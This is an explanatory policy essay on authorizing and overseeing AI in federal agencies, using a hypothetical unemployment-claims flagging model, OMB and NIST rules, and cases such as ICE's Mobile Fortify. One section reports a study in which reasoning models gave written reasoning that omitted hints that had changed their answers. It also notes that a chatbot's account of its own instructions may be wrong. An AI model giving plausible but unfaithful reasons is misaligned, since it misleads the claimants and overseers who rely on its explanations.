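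Amsterdam's experience is also the reason for the check after three months. A model can pass a test on old claims and then behave differently on new ones. If the region's 20,000 claims arrive evenly through the year, about 800 sound claims from people with several employers will have come in by then. That is too few to show that the rate is below 4%, but 42 wrong flags among them would be strong evidence that the rate had risen above the limit, and the agency should then switch the flagging off.

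Several parts of the condition are value choices. Using the false positive rate as the measure gives people who filed correctly priority over taxpayers who want errors caught. At national scale, a 4% limit would permit 640 wrongly delayed payments a year among people with several jobs, compared with 1,600 now. A statistician can work out how many more bad claims a 3% limit would let through, but has no special authority to say whether sparing another 160 families a delay justifies letting them through. Counting an unclear result as a failure is also a value choice, because it puts the burden of doubt on the agency instead of the claimants.

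The director of claims should make these choices because the director accepts the AI risk. But the director has a backlog to clear and would find a limit of 6% convenient. The agency should therefore ask claimants' groups for their views before it chooses a vendor, while it can still change the measure or decide not to use a model. Amsterdam first presented its plan to the welfare recipients' council in the fall of 2021, about two years after design began. The city dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's objections, but went ahead with the pilot that the council had asked it to abandon.

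## Writing a transparency condition that can be checked

The fairness condition limits how many sound claims the model may flag, but it doesn't require anyone to tell claimants why their money is late. A transparency condition could require this, but an assessor can check it only if it states who receives the information, what it contains and when it arrives. If it said only "the system shall be transparent", the vendor could deliver 300 pages of technical documents, the agency could put up a web page about its use of AI, and both could say they had complied.

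### What each audience needs

The CIO needs the test results and the model's known limits, but the limits tend to disappear as staff summarize one another's summaries. To prevent this, a rule can require the test report to end with a numbered list of limits, such as "not tested on seasonal workers," and the summary for the CIO to repeat that list word for word. Anyone can check this by comparing the two documents.

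Caseworkers need to know that more than half of the claims model's flags are wrong, or they may treat a flag as evidence against the claimant. OMB requires agencies to assess operators as well as train them, so the agency has good reason to test whether the training worked. It could give each of 20 caseworkers a mix of old claims, including 10 that the model wrongly flagged, and require the group to clear at least 180 of those 200 wrongly flagged claims. Another 20 caseworkers should see the same claims without the flags, to check whether the claims are difficult even without them.

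A federal court case about humanities grants involved operators who lacked this knowledge. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used ChatGPT to review grant descriptions for links to "DEI," or diversity, equity and inclusion. The employee who entered the prompts did not define the term or know how ChatGPT interpreted it, Bloomberg (2026) reported. Without knowing that, an employee can't tell which answers to distrust. The government terminated more than 1,400 grants. The judge found its actions unconstitutional and criticized the prompts as ill-defined and lacking context, according to the Miami Herald.

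Claimants need to know that a model flagged their claim, why it did so and how to object. OMB no longer requires agencies to notify them, but it still requires agencies to offer appeals for "any negative impacts, when appropriate," which is broad enough to include a delay. OMB also lets agencies extend an existing appeals process to decisions made with AI. If that process begins only when the agency denies a claim, a claimant whose payment is late cannot appeal the delay, so the agency would have to add an earlier review.

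The agency logs every flag and every letter, so it can check whether a letter went out within two working days of each flag. The logs don't record whether people understand the letter, so the agency could show a draft to 20 claimants and ask each of them why the payment is late, what they can send and whom they can call.

The public needs enough information to judge whether the agency should use the model at all. Some entries in the 2026 AI inventories were incomplete, and even a complete entry can list the model without giving the gap between the two false positive rates. Before the model goes live, the agency could also publish the impact assessment, with the error rates for each group, on a dated web page that would serve as evidence of compliance.

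### When the stated reason is not the real one

A reason helps a claimant only if it is true, and an AI system can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. The reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily accurate.

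Developers have since replaced both models, and the hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down, so the percentages may be different for newer models or harder tasks. But the study is still a good argument for checking the reasons a chatbot gives when it writes claimants' letters.

The claims model produces a score without reasons, so agencies commonly run a second program to estimate how much each factor contributed to the score. These estimates can be misleading when factors often occur together. For example, people with several employers often have gaps between jobs, so the program may attribute to the gaps an effect that comes from the number of employers.

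Suppose the model flags every claim that scores above 70. A claimant with three employers and a five-week gap scores 78, and the program lists the gap as the main reason. A tester removes the gap from a copy of the claim, and the score falls only to 74. The tester then restores the gap and reduces the number of employers to one, and the score falls to 61, so the number of employers was the better explanation. A claimant given the first explanation might have spent a week collecting documents about the gap.

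The agency can turn this into a test of the letters. Testers take 200 flagged claims, change the factor stated in each letter to an ordinary value, and check whether the claim is still flagged. If either of two factors would have been enough to flag a claim, the letter should name both and the testers should change both. If at most 12 of the 200 claims stay flagged, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of its letters give a reason that fails this test.

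A simpler model would avoid much of the problem. OMB tells agencies to aim for models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible." If the model added points for each of 15 factors, the agency could see the reason for a score in the points each factor contributed. A simpler model may also be less accurate, so the agency should run both on the same claims before it accepts the vendor's word that only the complicated one is accurate enough.

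### The model's reason and the legal reason

Even a correct explanation of the flag would not justify denying the claim. "You had three employers" explains why the model flagged the claim for a check, but having three employers doesn't make anyone ineligible. A denial needs a rule and a finding of fact, such as "you earned $640 in a week when the limit was $500," which the claimant can dispute with a pay stub.

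A denial that follows a flag should cite both the flag and the legal reason, even when the legal reason is valid. Suppose a caseworker finds that a flagged claimant reported one week's pay in the wrong month and denies the claim under a rule that allows it. An unflagged claimant may have made the same error and been paid because nobody checked the claim. A denial letter that cites only the rule could be legally complete and still not explain why the first claimant lost the benefit and the second did not.

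Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's note on the ruling in the grants case, reports the court's view that AI-generated classifications and rationales became part of the decision process without enough review or understanding of how ChatGPT had produced them. The same could happen in the claims agency if software also drafted the legal reason. A caseworker with a long queue could approve a fluent paragraph about excess earnings without opening the pay records. The agency should have the caseworker identify the document that proves the fact, which takes a few seconds if the caseworker has read it.

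### What a vendor has to reveal

Vendors often treat their models as trade secrets, but agencies can demand a lot of information before they buy. Their main basis for doing so is OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to extend them.

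For the benefits chatbot, the agency can also use M-26-04, OMB's memorandum on unbiased AI.

| Information | What the agency can ask for | What querying the model can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Access and time for independent tests on data the vendor can't see, plus details of the vendor's own test procedures | Nearly everything, if the agency has enough claims with known answers |
| Training data | Enough description to complete the impact assessment | Little; tests can reveal a pattern but not the files that caused it |
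| Changes | Notice before new AI features, and a return to the old version if a new one falls short | Some; the agency can resubmit old claims and see that the scores have changed, but not why |
| Chatbot instructions and filters | The standing instructions that shape answers, and the types of output the vendor blocks | Little; the chatbot's own account of its instructions may be wrong |
| Model weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output | For language models, OMB advises against compelling disclosure where practicable | Most of what a claimant needs, as long as the agency can still run the same version |

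OMB does not make all of these mandatory. It requires a contract term on independent testing, says agencies should consider one on notice of new features, and encourages one on returning to an older version. For chatbots, an agency may ask for the instructions and filters if its planned use calls for more than the minimum documents. An agency that buys through a reseller may still get little information because, as OMB acknowledges, it then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

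The caution about weights limits the claims agency less than it might seem, because a list of several million numbers would not tell a caseworker why the model flagged a claim. The caseworker can often find out by changing one detail and resubmitting the claim, but only while the version that produced the flag is still available. If the vendor replaces the model in May without keeping the old version, nobody can rerun a claim from April. OMB tells agencies to ensure that the components needed to operate and monitor a system remain available for as long as necessary. The contract should therefore require the vendor to keep every version the agency has used until the last appeal is over.

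The agency must also obtain permission to publish. Under M-25-22, a contract may not stop an agency from disclosing the vendor's test methods and results internally, so the director of claims can discuss them with the CIO. This does not give the agency a right to put the results on its website or explain a flag to a claimant, so the contract needs a separate sentence granting each of those rights.

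An agency that pays for a custom model is in a stronger position. OMB requires agencies to share custom-developed code and models across the government and, where practicable, to release the code publicly. Exceptions cover contractual obligations and risks to an agency's programs. The agency might reasonably withhold a fraud-detection model, but it would make that decision itself.

### Privacy notices

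The agency already has to publish some information about how it uses claimants' data. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires it to notify the public when it creates or changes a system of records about individuals. The notice covers the types of data, their intended uses and how people can review and correct their own information. The E-Government Act of 2002 also requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information.

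OMB has not explained how these assessments should deal with AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO asked 12 experts about AI and privacy and compared OMB's guidance with ten of the challenges they named. OMB had fully addressed two, the need for staff with the right skills and the difficulty of scaling up AI with privacy protections. It had partially addressed the other eight, including the lack of transparency about how AI uses sensitive data.

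GAO graded written guidance, so the result does not show how well agencies protect privacy in practice. "Partially addressed" is also a broad category, covering any guidance that addresses some but not all aspects of a challenge. OMB does not tell agencies how to make sure people understand what they are consenting to, or how to test a model on sensitive data without exposing the data. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks and issue guidance or share information on the eight challenges. OMB did not comment on the draft.

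The claims agency doesn't have to wait for OMB. It could add a paragraph to its privacy assessment saying that a model scores each claim, and explaining which data the model uses and what happens after it flags one. An assessor could check that the data named in the paragraph match the list of inputs in the vendor's documents.

### Which AI material the agency must keep

A claimant who appeals in the fall needs evidence about a flag from the spring. Whether the agency still has that evidence depends partly on whether it counts as a federal record. In August, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) set out how agencies should decide. Agencies should look at how they used the material, for instance whether they relied on it in a decision, circulated it or built it into their own systems, because using an AI platform does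 not create a federal record by itself.

Under that approach, the score and the flag are probably records, because the agency's system stores them and caseworkers act on them. Software such as the model is a record if the agency created it, paid a contractor to create it or significantly modified a commercial product, but an unmodified commercial model is not a record. The agency could therefore keep a score of 78 for years after the commercial model that produced it is gone.

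The score itself may not be kept either. National Archives guidance allows agencies to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. An agency could argue that the score was merely a step toward the caseworker's decision and delete it once the decision was on file. That would be a poor reading of the guidance for a benefits agency, because the guidance also says that records policies must protect the rights of people affected by the agency's actions. But each agency decides for itself which records are intermediary, so the authorization should state how long to keep the score.

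In the grants case, the court relied extensively on the prompts and outputs to reconstruct how the government had made its decisions, Sidley notes. Under the new guidance, prompts are likely to be records if the agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business. Material that stays only on an outside platform such as ChatGPT may not be. Staff who leave their prompts there could make a decision much harder to examine later, even without meaning to.

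### The dispute over AI in rulemaking

Good records help only people who know that AI was involved. This is now disputed in federal rulemaking, where agencies publish a proposed regulation, take public comments and then issue a final version with their reasons.

In January, officials at the Department of Transportation discussed a plan to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. ProPublica's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) reports that the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough." The attraction is speed, since complex rules can take years to write. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is using generative AI to analyze public comments. Former officials warn that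 courts may overturn rules made with such tools.

Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, opposes any government use of AI in rulemaking, but it expects the practice to continue and so recommends ways to limit the harm. The law professor Bridget Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help, though not with policy decisions. Dooling worries that nobody can challenge improper use without knowing which rules involved AI. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Dooling argues that agencies don't disclose AI use for particular rules and that AI-written text can pass unnoticed.

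The public may already have a right to some of this information. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how agencies make rules, requires an agency to disclose the critical facts behind a proposal and explain the assumptions of any computer model it uses. Ascher's organization, Governing for Impact, asked the Office of Personnel Management which AI product, if any, it had used for one proposed rule. It also requested the prompts, the outputs and the checks staff had made. Ascher concedes that the disclosure requirement may not cover every use of AI.

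The argument seems stronger for tools that sort comments than for tools that draft text. The public has never known which staff member wrote a given paragraph of a regulation, and the agency remains responsible for the final wording. But a sorting tool could misfile a serious objection, and the officials responsible for the rule might never read it. The claims model is closer to the sorting tool, because it determines which people a caseworker examines.

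Agencies list many rulemaking tools in their AI inventories. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes one, reported by the Treasury, that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents. But the inventories don't show which rules a tool helped write, and a claimant could not learn from an entry for the claims model that it had delayed their payment. Some groups have gone to court for such information, including Student Defense (2025), which sued the Education Department in October 2025 over its alleged use of AI to review comments and draft responses. A benefits agency could give claimants this information in a letter, so that they would not need to sue for it.

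### What disclosure costs

Disclosure can help people cheat. If claimants learn that having had several employers makes a flag more likely, some may leave a job off the form. A fraud ring could file dozens of claims and compare the letters to work out how the model scores them. The agency can reduce this risk by naming the main factor but not the exact score or the threshold, and by checking some unflagged claims at random so that no set of answers guarantees a claim will escape review. Honest claimants can't change how many employers they had last year, so telling them about this factor does little harm. If people could avoid a flag by omitting a job the agency couldn't discover another way, the model would be unreliable even without the letters.

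Technical documents can also help attackers. The CIO needs to know where the model runs, who can change it and which weaknesses remain, but a claimant doesn't. The agency can publish the system's purpose, inputs and error rates, and keep the security details in the authorization package. It should list what it removed from the public version and why, so that it doesn't use security as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing error rate.

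Publishing results by group can expose individuals. If a small office reports that the model wrongly flagged the only claimant over 70, neighbors may know who it was. The agency can combine small groups before publishing and still give the full results to the independent reviewer.

The letters and reviews would add a modest amount of work. The agency would send about 6,000 letters a year, most of them automatically. If one claimant in ten asked for a review and each review took half an hour, staff would spend 300 hours a year on reviews. If the ordinary manual check also takes half an hour, the agency already spends 3,000 hours a year checking flagged claims. Some reviews would also save work by catching a mistake before it led to a formal appeal.

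Staff may also write less candidly when they know that outsiders will read the assessment. A reviewer might replace "nobody has tested this on seasonal workers" with "testing is ongoing." The agency could keep early drafts internal and publish the final concerns with the director's answers, but some caution would probably remain. The word-for-word list of limits helps because the CIO would see the same list as the public, so a vague entry would leave both uninformed.

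### A clause for the claims model

The CIO could attach the following clause to the authorization for the region. The director of claims would choose the deadlines and limits with claimants' groups, except for the limit on the number of failed reasons, which a statistician can calculate.

| Part | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIO | The package gives error rates for each group, the version tested and a numbered list of known limits, which the summary repeats word for word | The test report and the summary, side by side |
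| Caseworkers | Before handling flagged claims, caseworkers learn how often flags are wrong and which claims nobody has tested; as a group, they clear at least 90% of wrongly flagged test claims | Training records and test results |
| Notice | The agency sends a letter within two working days of every flag; at least 18 of 20 claimants who try the letter can explain it | A match between the flag log and the letter log; notes from the trial |
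| Reasons | The letter names the main factor or factors; at most 12 of 200 flags remain when testers change them | Edited claims and their scores |
| Review | On request, a person who has not worked on the claim reviews the delay within five working days and can release the payment | Dates and outcomes of all reviews |
| Time limit | The agency pays after 15 working days and finishes the check later, unless a caseworker has recorded a specific problem or the law forbids payment | Payment log |
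| Denial | The letter gives the rule, the facts and the supporting document, states that a model selected the claim and explains how to appeal | A random sample of denials |
| Public | The inventory entry and the impact assessment are online before launch, with a list of anything removed | Dated web pages |
| Records | The agency keeps the inputs, score, stated reason, model version and caseworker's decision until all appeals end, and for at least three years | A test in which staff retrieve 20 old claims |
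| Vendor | The vendor keeps every version available for the same period and lets the agency publish test results and explain flags to claimants | The signed contract and a rerun of old claims |
| Failure | If more than 1% of letters in a month are late or missing, the flagging stops until the agency fixes the cause | Monthly report to the CIO |

A claimant with a delayed payment would then receive a letter like this:

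> Your payment is on hold while a caseworker checks your claim. We expect to finish by March 20.
>
> A computer model selected your claim for this check. The model does not decide whether you qualify, and more than half of the claims it selects turn out to be correct.
>
> It selected your claim mainly because you reported three employers in the past year. Having several employers does not disqualify you.
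>
> You do not have to send us anything, but recent pay stubs from each employer may help us finish sooner.
>
> If you think we have made a mistake, or you may miss rent or another essential bill, you can call the number below to ask for a review. Someone who has not worked on your claim will answer within five working days and can release your payment.
>
> If we deny your claim, we will send you a separate letter with the rule and the facts behind our decision. You will be able to appeal.

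## Keeping, changing and withdrawing the authorization

The fairness and transparency clauses give the CIO something to check, but the authorization is based on evidence about one version of the model, one group of caseworkers and one mix of claims. A year later, the vendor may have retrained the model, half the caseworkers may have left, and a factory closure may have changed who files claims. The agency has to notice such changes and determine which ones require a new authorization decision.

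### Who watches the system after launch

In the last step of the Risk Management Framework, the system owner and the senior security and privacy officials look for changes to the system and its surroundings. Assessors keep retesting the controls, and the owner keeps the authorization package up to date. At regular intervals set by the agency, the CIO receives a report that summarizes at least the changes to the plans, the assessments and the list of unfixed weaknesses. The CIO then decides whether the risk is still acceptable and can withdraw the authorization if it is not.

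NIST includes people in what the agency must monitor, so layoffs count as a change, just as new software does. NIST also warns that changes made by outside providers can be difficult to detect, which is the main concern with a vendor's model.

As one of the minimum practices, agencies must also monitor high-impact AI for harmful effects. The Chief AI Officer sets up the process, but OMB does not name anyone who must read the results. The director of claims, who accepted the risk of wrongly delaying people's payments, might therefore never learn if wrongful delays doubled. The claims agency can avoid this by sending the CIO and the director the same monthly report, with error rates next to the security findings.

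### When a change needs a new decision

NIST and OMB set different thresholds for significant changes. NIST's "significant change" is one likely to make a real difference to a system's security or privacy. OMB's "significant modification" is an update to the AI, or to the conditions of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading.

| Change to the claims model | Significant change (NIST)? | Significant modification (OMB)? |
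|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model without telling the agency | Perhaps not, if the data, access and safeguards stay the same | Yes, if the error rates have moved enough to make the old test results misleading |
| Staff in state offices start using the flags | Probably, because more people can see claimants' files | Yes, if the new staff lack the training or handle flags differently |
| The agency uses the scores to decide which past payments to recover | Probably, if it involves new data or a new mission; otherwise arguable | Yes; OMB's definition includes a significant change of purpose |

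OMB's test suits the claims model better, because a change can make the 2% and 10% false positive rates wrong while leaving every security control intact. But only NIST's test sends the decision back to the official who authorized the whole system. The agency should therefore write into the authorization that any significant modification of the AI also counts as a significant change.

Neither definition helps if nobody notices the update. The earlier authorization forbids the vendor to change the model without written consent, but the agency also needs a way to detect changes. It could rerun 200 old claims every night and compare the new scores with the originals. It should compare scores, not just flags, because retraining usually moves nearly every score a little. If an update changed the flag on only 1% of claims, a comparison of flags would miss it about 13% of the time. This method works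 for a model that always gives the same claim the same score. The chatbot may word an answer differently each time, so someone would have to grade its answers instead.

Systems can take on new purposes more gradually, particularly on shared platforms. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is building a common data and AI layer across its enforcement systems and has already deployed 12 AI applications, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). Once an agency has authorized such a platform, staff may see the next application as a small addition, even though it could affect people in entirely new ways.

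Officials can also avoid reauthorization by calling a change insignificant. In a 2009 comment on a draft of NIST's framework, preserved in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), Dan Philpott wrote that many agencies had decided, largely for this reason, that no change was ever significant. He also worried that agencies would put off useful upgrades to avoid the process. The claims agency could weaken both incentives by repeating only the tests that the change affects and promising a decision within 20 working days.

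### Authorization without an end date

An agency can replace the fixed end date with ongoing authorization, often called continuous authorization. The authorizing official reviews the system's condition as reports come in and keeps deciding whether the risk is acceptable. NIST's *Monitor Step Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) explains that the 2018 revision of the framework made ongoing authorization a separate task. The agency must already have a working monitoring process for both the organization and the system. OMB's AI memorandum lists continuous authorization for AI among the policies that agencies had to revisit in 2025.

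Ongoing authorization is appealing for AI. A three-year authorization makes little sense for a model that changes every month, and a full new authorization every month would be impossible. If the agency can measure what matters automatically and quickly, ongoing authorization gives the CIO fresher evidence for less work. Such measurement is realistic for open accounts, missing software patches and unexpected model versions.

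It is much less realistic for harm to claimants. The agency knows the number of flags the same day, but it learns that a flag was wrong only after a caseworker checks the claim, and it may learn of a wrongful denial only after an appeal. A dashboard could therefore show current security status beside error rates that are months old.

Weekly error rates also vary by chance when there are few claims. In a region with 20,000 claims a year, about 62 sound claims a week come from people with several jobs. A model with a true false positive rate of exactly 4% would wrongly flag five or more of them (at least 8%) in about one week in ten. An official who reacted to each bad week would keep switching off a model that had not changed, and one who got used to the false alarms would ignore a real one.

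The claims agency could use ongoing authorization for the system as a whole and keep an end date for the flagging. The payroll-like parts would no longer need periodic reauthorization, but the director and the CIO would still have to review the effects on claimants and sign again every year.

### How a safeguard can lapse

An agency can stop applying one of OMB's minimum practices without breaking the rules. The Chief AI Officer can waive the practice, an official can determine that the AI use is not high-impact after all, or the agency can return the use to a pilot or discontinue it.

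| Route | Who decides | Grounds | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision downward | The practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or be an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | Report to OMB within 30 days, annual certification, reassessment after significant changes, public summary with reasons |
| Determination that the use is not high-impact | An appropriate agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | The output is not a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect | OMB can ask for it, the Chief AI Officer can reverse it, and the agency publishes a summary |
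| Return to pilot | The Chief AI Officer, by certifying the pilot | Limited scale and duration, with the other pilot conditions | Central tracking; practices still apply where practicable |
| Discontinuation | The agency | The use does not comply, or the agency no longer wants it | The agency removes the AI function safely |

A waiver is the most honest way to keep a noncompliant system running, because the agency admits that a safeguard is missing and says why, but it also takes the most work. A determination removes all seven practices at once, needs no annual certification and can come from an official below the Chief AI Officer, so an agency that wants less paperwork will naturally consider it first.

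None of these decisions changes the authorization to operate. If the CIO has limited the false positive rate to 4%, a waiver of OMB's testing practice does not lift that limit. But a term that only refers to OMB's practices can lose its effect when they no longer apply. Suppose the authorization says only that the flagging may run "in compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact AI." If an official later determines that the model is not high-impact, that term requires nothing. The CIO should therefore write the specific safeguards into the authorization.

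### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3, 2026 deadline for the minimum practices, and compared some of their answers with their published inventories. The results varied a great deal:

| Agency | What it reported or published | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | All nine compliance fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams | How well the practices work |
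| Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory changed from high-impact to not high-impact | Why; the department did not comment |
| Environmental Protection Agency | A records management system changed to not high-impact | When its one deployed high-impact use would meet all the requirements |
| State | One high-impact use retired and some practices in place for the other two | How anyone could appeal, since neither entry described a process |
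| General Services Administration | No use terminated for noncompliance | Which uses are high-impact, because the inventory did not sort them by risk |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply to FedScoop | Nearly everything |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses at all.

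Waivers were rare, and the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with one in use. Its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. But the department also listed the tool as not high-impact, in which case it did not need a waiver. Staff were either being unusually careful or unsure how waivers and that listing fit together.

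Agencies fill in the inventories themselves, so a completed field is weak evidence that a practice protects anyone. The inventories also cover the practices only for uses that an agency has labeled high-impact. Veterans Affairs has 90 entries, but the two chat tools that worried its inspector general were outside the high-impact category. Homeland Security's inventory has a known accuracy problem. GAO recommended that the department verify its entries, and the department agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open.

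The deadline prompted some agencies to review the tools they were running, and a few retired tools or moved them out of service. Lack of time does not explain the remaining gaps very well. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. Homeland Security had a stronger reason for delay than most agencies, because a partial shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days.

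### Mobile Fortify

Homeland Security's best-known high-impact use is Mobile Fortify, a phone app for immigration agents. An agent photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the image to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBP's systems search government records and return possible matches. Officials said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*.

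ICE began using the app on May 20, 2025. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for that year, published in January 2026, lists the app's authorization to operate as "Yes", but lists pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, the independent review, monitoring, operator training, the fail-safe and the appeal process as in progress. ICE had therefore been using an authorized system on real people for eight months without finishing those practices. OMB requires the impact assessment before deployment, and ICE deployed the app after OMB issued the memorandum, though the department could argue that OMB gave it until April to document the practices.

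The entry also shows how responsibility can end up with neither of two organizations. Lawmakers had asked whether and how ICE tested the app. The department answered, MeriTalk reported, that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models, which CBP owns and operates. CBP may well have tested them, but its tests would not measure what happens when ICE agents use them on a dark street.

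Privacy review followed a similar course. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025) reports that a preliminary analysis found the app required a privacy impact assessment, but privacy officers decided that existing documents were enough. Advocacy groups wrote the letter to criticize the app, but it quotes the government's own decision.

The department defends Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool that has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. That would be a substantial benefit, and a completed impact assessment should contain figures to support the claim. In June, the department was still analyzing the app's effects, according to La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*. The department also said that agents confirm the results and that the AI output is neither the sole nor the principal basis for enforcement. The second statement is hard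 to reconcile with the app's high-impact label, which OMB applies only when the output is a principal basis.

Local police may also be getting the app. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a government document about a version for local officers working under ICE's authority. More than 1,000 agencies could receive this version, which Biometric Update believes is Mobile Fortify. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some already had access by June.

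This is very probably a significant modification under OMB's definition. Local officers have different training and meet people in different settings, such as traffic stops. They also see less, because the app returns either a message not to detain the person under ICE's jurisdiction or a code for getting more information from ICE. An evaluation of federal agents who can see the possible matches would not reliably predict what a deputy does with a code. Whether NIST's test also requires a new authorization depends mostly on how the agencies control access and protect the photographs.

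The public rules have also become harder to find. Homeland Security removed a department-wide policy on face recognition from its website, according to Biometric Update's *DHS surveillance spending tops $2.9B as domestic enforcement architecture expands* (2026). The removal alone does not prove that the department rescinded the policy.

### Whether reclassification is correction or avoidance

Before the deadline, Homeland Security had already determined that many of its presumed high-impact AI uses were not high-impact. Its January inventory listed 46 such uses, alongside 51 active uses that it classified as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 is a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records. The department reasoned that the tool produces only standardized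 addresses, which are not a principal basis for a decision about anyone. That may be true of a decision to deport someone, but it is less convincing for a decision about which address officers visit.

The department published an updated inventory in July, more than three months late. It had filled in most of the missing risk management sections, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), whose report does not mention Mobile Fortify. But several uses had also changed status:

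- CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers, gave no reason and erased the risk management information it had published.
- The department downgraded a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, explaining that it serves as an advanced search function.
- ICE moved a license plate reader back to a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025, and removed its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress."
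- ICE retired its "Hurricane Score," which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond.
- The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool to high-impact, but said an appeal process was not applicable.

Some reclassification is desirable. Officials labeled hundreds of tools in a hurry under a new definition, and they were bound to rate some too high and others too low. A general office assistant such as Copilot usually drafts text that a person then edits, so Energy's change is plausible. An agency that treats every tool as high-impact will also leave its few reviewers too little time to examine the dangerous ones.

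The less charitable reading is that agencies changed the label because they had not done the work. The license plate reader fits this reading best. After ten months in operation, it returned to the one status that allows unfinished safeguards, and ICE gave no sign of having reduced its scale. CBP's traveler tool fits less well. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said CBP had already done the work and then deleted the evidence. If so, CBP had little initial work left to avoid, although a downgrade would still spare it the continuing monitoring and the public entry.

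Better evidence could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | Expected after an honest correction | Expected after avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Changes spread through the year | Changes bunched around the deadline |
| Written reason | Specific to the tool, and dated before the label changed | Missing, or the same sentence for many tools |
| Unfinished practices | About as common among downgraded tools as among others | Much more common among downgraded tools |
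| Direction | Upgrades as well as downgrades | Almost all downgrades |
| Officials' decisions | Much the same when testers hide or alter the AI output | Different when testers hide or alter the output |

The test in the last row is the strongest because it checks the agency's actual claim. Suppose caseworkers deny 4% of a set of old claims when they see no flags, and 12% of the same claims when testers attach a false flag to each. The flag is then a principal basis for many of those denials, even if the agency has told its Chief AI Officer otherwise. An inspector general could run such a test on old files in a few weeks without affecting anyone.

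The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has encouraged more determinations of this kind. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM generally does not consider AI high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, review files before an offer or analyze hiring metrics. OPM's CIO, Adam Starr, said the August memo was meant for "overly cautious" agencies. Human oversight does not automatically exempt a tool, but OPM reasons that when an official conducts an independent review, that review justifies the decision.

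Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a summary or recommendation can heavily influence a hiring decision without making it. The objection is strongest when there are many applicants. If a tool ranks 500 people and an official carefully reviews the top 20, the official's judgment is the basis for the choice among those 20, but the ranking alone eliminated the other 480. OPM's test is reasonable, but an agency has to apply it to the applicants whose files nobody opened, just as the claims agency has to apply it to payments that stop before a caseworker reviews them.

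### Human oversight after staff cuts

OMB requires human oversight suited to each high-impact use, so an agency must maintain it after launch. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department said in October, after the department had lost staff and contract support, that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable". According to Will, Rojas would give AI agents minimal privileges and rely on continuous monitoring of the networks and tools.

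This is a serious proposal for IT work. Restricted access and network monitoring can stop an agent that tries to open the wrong database, perhaps faster than a tired employee would. They would not detect a wrongly denied claim, because a denial looks like ordinary network traffic. But Rojas is right that a rule protects no one if the agency lacks the staff to follow it. Such a rule may even do harm, because the agency will keep telling the public that a person checks every claim.

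Checking the claims agency's 6,000 flagged claims a year takes about 3,000 hours, roughly the working time of two caseworkers. If one leaves, the other can spend only 15 minutes on each claim instead of 30. About 53 of every 100 flags are wrong. A careful caseworker might clear 50 of those, while a hurried one might clear 30 and uphold the other 23. The agency's figures might then improve because it recorded fewer wrong flags, even though more people lost money they were owed.

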